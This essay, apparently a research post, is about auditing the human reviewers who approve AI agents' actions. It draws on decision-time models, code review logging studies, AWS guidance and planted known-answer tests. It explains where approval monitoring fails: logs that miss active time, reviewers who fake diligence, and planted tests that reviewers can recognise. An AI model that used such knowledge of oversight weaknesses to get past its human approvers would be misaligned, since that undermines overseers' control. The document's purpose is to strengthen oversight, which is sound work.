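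However, signal detection theory can't separate care from ease. The careful reviewer on the hard request and the careless reviewer on the somewhat easier one are both right 86% of the time, so in this analysis they would look equally good at telling cases apart. An analyst also needs their decision times to see that the careful one demands more evidence.

### Reading the case from the time

If a person's caution stays about the same, we should also be able to infer from her decision times which cases she found hard. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether this works well enough to tell how strongly people prefer one option to another.

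In one experiment, 61 people began with the same choice, which was whether to accept a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who gives losses 1.6 times as much weight as gains would find accepting and declining equally good. Forty-four people declined, and from their answers alone we can infer only that most of them probably gave losses more than 1.6 times as much weight as gains. But those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 choices in the experiment (a rank correlation of 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, slower answers went with greater loss aversion. The correlation was similar, but the group was too small for it to be statistically significant.

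Konovalov and Krajbich then tried to estimate people's preferences without using their choices. They took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions and calculated the preference that would have made the person indifferent between the options in each one. For example, someone with a discount rate of 0.02 a day is indifferent between $40 in 30 days and $25 today, because 40 / (1 + 30 × 0.02) = 25. They averaged these values to get an estimate for each person. The estimates correlated with choice-based estimates at 0.44 to 0.71, and did better than those from a drift-diffusion model fitted to all the decision times.

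They used only the slowest decisions because a quick decision can occur however close the options are, while a very slow one is rare unless the options are nearly equal. This is true in a laboratory where a typical choice takes one to three seconds and participants stay in the room. But in an approval log, the slowest 10% of decisions would mostly be requests that waited over lunch or overnight.

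One of their results suggests that long decision times could be useful if an auditor can exclude waiting time. In two of the experiments, people faced every choice twice. Choices that they later reversed had taken a median of 1.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.17 for choices they repeated. In the gambling experiment, the times were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how close the two options were in value. If reviewers behave the same way, they would be most likely to reverse their slowest approvals on another day. That is a reason to have someone check those approvals rather than count them as the most thorough.

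Konovalov and Krajbich warn that slower, more complex decisions may be different. If people sometimes work through a problem logically, a long decision time could mean careful thought. One researcher might then conclude from a long time that the person was very well informed, while another might conclude that the person had no evidence favoring either option.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to help software learn what people like. The motivating example is a shop that shows customers one product after another. Most customers skip nearly everything, so their choices give little indication of which products they almost bought and which they would never consider, but the time they took to decide might.

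The method scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average score by the average decision time. In the diffusion model, this ratio equals the drift rate divided by half the caution. The careless reviewer's average score is 0.46 on the hard request and 0.96 on the easy one, and his average times, in units of ten seconds, are 0.92 and 0.48. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which correctly implies that the easy request is four times as clear to him.

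Decision times add the most information when the choices are lopsided. Suppose the reviewer decides 50 requests with a drift rate of 2 and another 50 with a drift rate of 4. He would make about one mistake in the first set and almost certainly none in the second, so his answers barely distinguish the two sets. But his average times would be 4.8 and 2.5 seconds, and 50 decisions are enough to show that difference. When preferences were weak, times added little information beyond the choices.

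The researchers tested the method in simulations based on three sets of real choices. Software that used both choices and decision times picked the best option more often than software that used choices alone, and it made little difference whether the software was given people's non-decision time. But the simulated people decided according to a fitted diffusion model, so the results show how useful decision times would be if real people behaved that way. The paper notes that times may be unreliable among people working online, whose attention varies.

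The method also works only if caution stays the same from case to case. For the careful reviewer on the easy request, the ratio is 1.08, about half the careless reviewer's ratio on the same request. An analyst who combined their records would conclude that the request was harder for the careful reviewer, when she had only taken more care over it.

Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty without using decision times, because in his model people give up quickly on very hard cases. The researcher adds a small payment, such as one cent, for one of the two answers and measures how much more often people choose it. The payment changes more decisions in hard cases, where people stop while still unsure, than in easy ones, where they soon become nearly certain of the right answer.

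Suppose the reviewer who earns one point for a right answer and loses 0.01 points per second also gets a bonus of 0.1 points whenever she answers "refuse", and that each of the two answers is right half the time. By Gonçalves's equations, the bonus raises her share of refusals from 50% to 50.2% on easy cases, where she is normally right 98% of the time, and to 58% on hard cases, where she is normally right 73% of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know which answers were right, so the test also suits choices that depend on personal preference. Gonçalves reports that experiments he is conducting with colleagues support it.

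A company could use the test to learn which kinds of request its reviewers find hard, if it were willing to pay them for refusing some good ones. But in Gonçalves's equations, the size of the bonus's effect depends on the square of the drift rate divided by the cost of time. If a reviewer's cost of time is four times as high, she reacts to the bonus as if the drift rate were half as high. Gonçalves therefore requires the same mix of people to face both kinds of case. If the bonus had a larger effect on the night shift than on the day shift, the company couldn't tell whether the night shift had harder requests or was in more of a hurry.

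## What would approval logs have to record besides time?

To tell a careful reviewer from one who had an easy case, an auditor needs to know how long the reviewer had the request open, how hard it was to judge and how often she gets such requests wrong. An ordinary approval log records none of this. If an agent asks to run a Python set-up script and a reviewer approves it 40 minutes after the request appears, the log contains only the request, her name, her decision and two timestamps.

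### What current guidance asks for

One AWS guide tells customers to record identities, timestamps, the operation under review and whether the request was passed to someone else, and to check the records periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, also from AWS, adds the reviewer's reasons to the list and advises companies to monitor how many requests are waiting. Neither guide recommends recording when the reviewer opened the request.

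Several publications from 2026 propose recording more than decision time. Reid and colleagues would track dwell time together with how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, and how often reviewers escalate a request, override the agent or catch a planted error. If a reviewer has more requests than she can sustain, they want the system to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Hsu and colleagues also use planted errors, and check that the screen names the specific resource the action will affect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort it takes and how well the system recovers.

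Planted errors are the most important item in these proposals because they provide an error rate, which decision times don't. But none of the lists includes how hard each request was to judge. Reid and colleagues set separate workload limits for each level of risk, but risk isn't the same as difficulty. A request to delete a customer database that nobody wanted deleted is dangerous but easy to judge, while a long change to a web page's layout may be harmless but hard to follow.

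AWS advises customers to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, so that she can make an informed decision. An auditor could later use the same material to help estimate how difficult the decision was, by giving it to several other people and seeing how long they take and whether they agree.

### How long she had the request open

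In the example, the reviewer may have had the request open for only 70 seconds of the 40 minutes. Recording this active time would exclude the time the request spent waiting in the queue.

Software companies have measured code review times for years, but measures with similar names can cover different intervals. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), some run from the publication of a code change to its acceptance, while others run until someone merges or closes it. *Nudge* (2020), on a Microsoft system that reminds people about overdue reviews, uses calendar time because it is easy to observe.

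Meta (2022) wanted to shorten the time that code changes spend waiting for reviewers, but feared that reviewers would respond by approving changes without reading them. It therefore tracked waiting time separately from "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which it expected to fall if rubber-stamping increased. Inferring less care from less time is safer than inferring more care from more time.

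*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes three randomised trials at Meta that measured time on the review page. One trial involved 12,500 authors who had sent code changes to a whole team instead of a named person. For half of them, the software also assigned a reviewer, chosen at random from the three most suitable. Their changes spent 11.6% less time in review, which includes waiting, but the time reviewers spent on the page did not change detectably (p = 0.37). The other two trials, with 82,000 code changes and 28,000 authors, also showed no detectable drop in page time.

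Random assignment makes this comparison fair. The two groups of code changes were about equally long and difficult on average, so a large difference in page time would probably have come from the new software. A company could also assign approval requests at random among qualified reviewers and record that it did so. The reviewers' average times would then be comparable, though one might still take longer because she reads slowly or leaves the page open.

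Rigby and colleagues did not check whether reviewers who spent longer on the page caught more defects. In *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues at Google combined records from dozens of programs, including the one for code review, and validated the resulting time measures against diaries. Agreement with the diaries is evidence that the measures correctly show what people were doing, which an approval log would also need to do, but it isn't evidence that they did it well.

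*Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) describes an attempt to detect when programmers were in "flow", a state of deep absorption. The logs were nearly identical for people who said they had been in flow and people who said they had not, so the project measured focused work instead. An approver's scrutiny may be just as hard to detect from activity logs alone.

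### What she opened

The length and type of a request help an auditor decide whether a decision time is unusual, and the reading floor and the lognormal model depend on them. Rigby and colleagues mention that SmartBear's code-review tool has recorded viewing times since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change. That comparison adjusts for length but not difficulty.

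A record of which details the reviewer opened is often more informative than decision time. If the approval page showed only the command and the reviewer never opened the script, she didn't read the script there. In an invented example, half of all approvals are careful, and reviewers open the script in 90% of careful approvals and 20% of careless ones. Opening the script then raises the chance that an approval was careful from 50% to 82%, and not opening it lowers the chance to 11%.

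The log should also record what the screen displayed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. If the page had no link to the script, the reviewer's failure to open it would be the designer's fault.

Even a reviewer who opens everything may look at the wrong evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI agents on tasks with defects that produced no warning. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so a detailed log would have made them look diligent, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied a lot. The paper concludes that activity, confidence and a correct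 final result are each insufficient to show whether someone is really overseeing an agent.

### Edits, questions, refusals and outcomes

If the reviewer asks why the script needs network access, changes the folder it writes to, or gives a written reason that mentions something specific in it, she has almost certainly read part of it. But when most requests are fine, a careful reviewer will often have nothing to ask or change, so an approval without comment is weak evidence of carelessness.

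Refusal rates also depend on the requests. A reviewer who refuses 5% may simply get worse requests than a colleague who refuses 1%.

Later outcomes can show whether a decision was right. If an approved script deletes files, somebody will probably notice. But the outcome of a refused request remains unknown, and harm may take months to appear. Outcomes also depend on which cases a reviewer gets.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a system that reviews code changes without a person. The changes it reviewed had to be undone a third as often as others and caused production incidents (failures in the live service) a fiftieth as often. But the system handles only changes that pass several safety checks, so they would probably have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish cause.

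Meta can compare changes of similar risk, using a statistical model that predicts how likely each one is to cause an incident. In one example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change in that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause one as a change outside it. Comparing reviewers within one risk group would be much fairer than comparing them overall. However, the model predicts harm rather than how hard a change is to review, and a reviewer may find a risky change perfectly clear.

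### Known-answer cases

Known-answer cases, which are mixed in with real ones and have a correct decision known in advance, avoid the long wait for outcomes. One might be a request to delete a folder outside the project, which the reviewer should refuse. Hsu and colleagues specify that the planted actions should be materially wrong but harmless, and that the system should intercept them so that nothing happens if the reviewer approves.

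Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 such cases. Her catch rate is 80%, but another 20 could easily have given a different result. To get a 95% interval, we can look for the true rates r at which her result would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors away:

(share caught − r)² = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / number of cases

The two solutions are the ends of the interval. The last column in this table assumes that the reviewer handles 100 requests a day and that two of them are planted:

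| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% | 10 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% | 25 |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% | 100 |

After two weeks, the company can't tell whether she misses one bad request in twelve or two in five. After nearly five months it has a useful estimate, but by then she may have become more or less careful.

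Ten reviewers together would produce 200 results in two weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate but too few to judge any one person reliably. For example, the team could catch 160 of 200 cases even if one reviewer caught none and the other nine caught about 18 each.

Known-answer cases also vary in difficulty. If neither reviewer in the earlier example starts out leaning toward approval or rejection, the careless one catches 98% of easy bad requests and the careful one 99.9%. For hard bad requests, the rates are 73% and 86%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 140 hard cases per reviewer, or nearly 500 easy ones. Cases so hard that both reviewers have to guess would not show any difference between them.

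Twenty cases are too few to rank two reasonably good reviewers, but they can identify the worst problem, a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The careless reviewer who starts 90% of the way to "approve" catches only 21% of hard bad requests. If he catches 4 of 20, the interval for his catch rate is 8% to 42%, well below the careful reviewer's 86%.

A high catch rate is meaningful only alongside the refusal rate on ordinary requests. A reviewer who refuses four requests in five without reading them will catch about 16 of 20 bad ones. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 while refusing only 2% of ordinary requests is telling good from bad.

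The known errors and active times are also the inputs for a method such as EZ-diffusion, which an analyst could use to estimate a reviewer's caution on a given kind of request, provided the planted cases resemble the real ones.

Planted requests are difficult to disguise as real ones. Reviewers may learn that they come from an unfamiliar account or mention a folder that doesn't exist. Suppose a reviewer recognises 10 of 20 planted requests as tests and refuses all 10, then catches 6 of the other 10. Her recorded catch rate is 80%, but her catch rate on the planted requests she takes to be real is 60%.

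Reid and colleagues suggest a more realistic approach, replaying near misses and other cases from the company's own history. Where nobody knows the right answer, people with enough time and resources work it out first. The company then compares their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Replays can test only for the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed, and a reviewer may remember the case.

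Planted cases also take attention away from real requests. Reviewing 200 of them at two minutes each takes every reviewer almost seven hours. Some of that time may be well spent, since a reviewer who sees a bad request every day has less reason to assume that the next one is fine.

### When reviewers know what the log measures

If a company tells its staff that approvals should take at least 30 seconds, they can decide as before and then wait until the 30 seconds are up, which lengthens their recorded times without making their decisions more accurate.

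A speaker in an interview published by Aviator, a software vendor, argues that time is one of the hardest measures to game. The speaker is discussing Meta's measure of how long programmers take to write a code change, and reasons that faking it would take time they don't want to spend. This is reasonable for writing code, but a reviewer can leave a request open while she answers her email. If the system stops counting when she changes windows, she can look at her phone instead.

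Records other than time are also easy to fake. A reviewer can open every file without reading any, or paste the same reason into every approval. Combining several measures reduces this risk to the extent that faking all of them is more work. The hardest to fake are results on known-answer cases, which are planted requests that should be refused. A reviewer who can't recognise them can catch more of them only by refusing more bad requests or by refusing more requests of every kind. If she did the latter, it would show in her refusal rate.

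The same speaker says that Meta knows exactly what its measure captures and doesn't apply it to individual programmers. An audit of approvals is harder to run without measuring individuals, because it usually concerns a named person's decision.

Detailed logs also amount to close surveillance of people at work. Rigby and colleagues describe protections at Meta, where researchers normally receive averages instead of individual records and the system removes identifying data after 90 days. Privacy agreements with employees prevent the company from releasing the data even in anonymised form.

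These protections conflict with the need for large samples. If each reviewer received two planted cases per workday, a company that removed names after 90 days would never have more than about 130 results per reviewer. It could keep reviewers' names, because auditors need them, on the decisions and store viewing times and opened files only as team totals. It would know whether its approval process works, but it would know less about which reviewers are careless.

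### Flagging slow approvals for a second look

An unusually long active time can still be a reason to have someone else review the request, because people in the laboratory were more likely to reverse their slower choices.

The example of the careless reviewer with equal numbers of hard and easy requests shows how much this might help. He takes more than ten seconds over 21 of every 100 decisions, and those 21 contain about a third of his mistakes. Rechecking 21 decisions at random would find about a fifth of them.

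The flag would miss many mistakes that come from habit. When the same reviewer starts close to "approve", he approves a hard bad request in only 2.3 seconds on average. The company would also need to recheck a random sample of ordinary approvals and investigate those that were too quick for anyone to have read the request.

A workable rule might flag the 5% of approvals that were slowest relative to the usual active time for requests of that length and type. With 1,000 approvals a week, a second reviewer would check 50, which would take just over four hours at five minutes each. She should judge each request without knowing the first reviewer's decision, or she may simply agree with it.

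An irreversible action has to get its second look before it happens. At Meta, bots' code changes that pass automated review take effect only after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. An approval system could delay acting on slow approvals in the same way.

The flag should not affect the first reviewer's record. Credit for slow approvals would give her a reason to wait before clicking, and a penalty would give her a reason to hurry through the hardest requests.

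The flagged cases may also show that one kind of request is unusually hard to judge. If most of them are requests to run a set-up script, the company can put the script's contents on the approval page.
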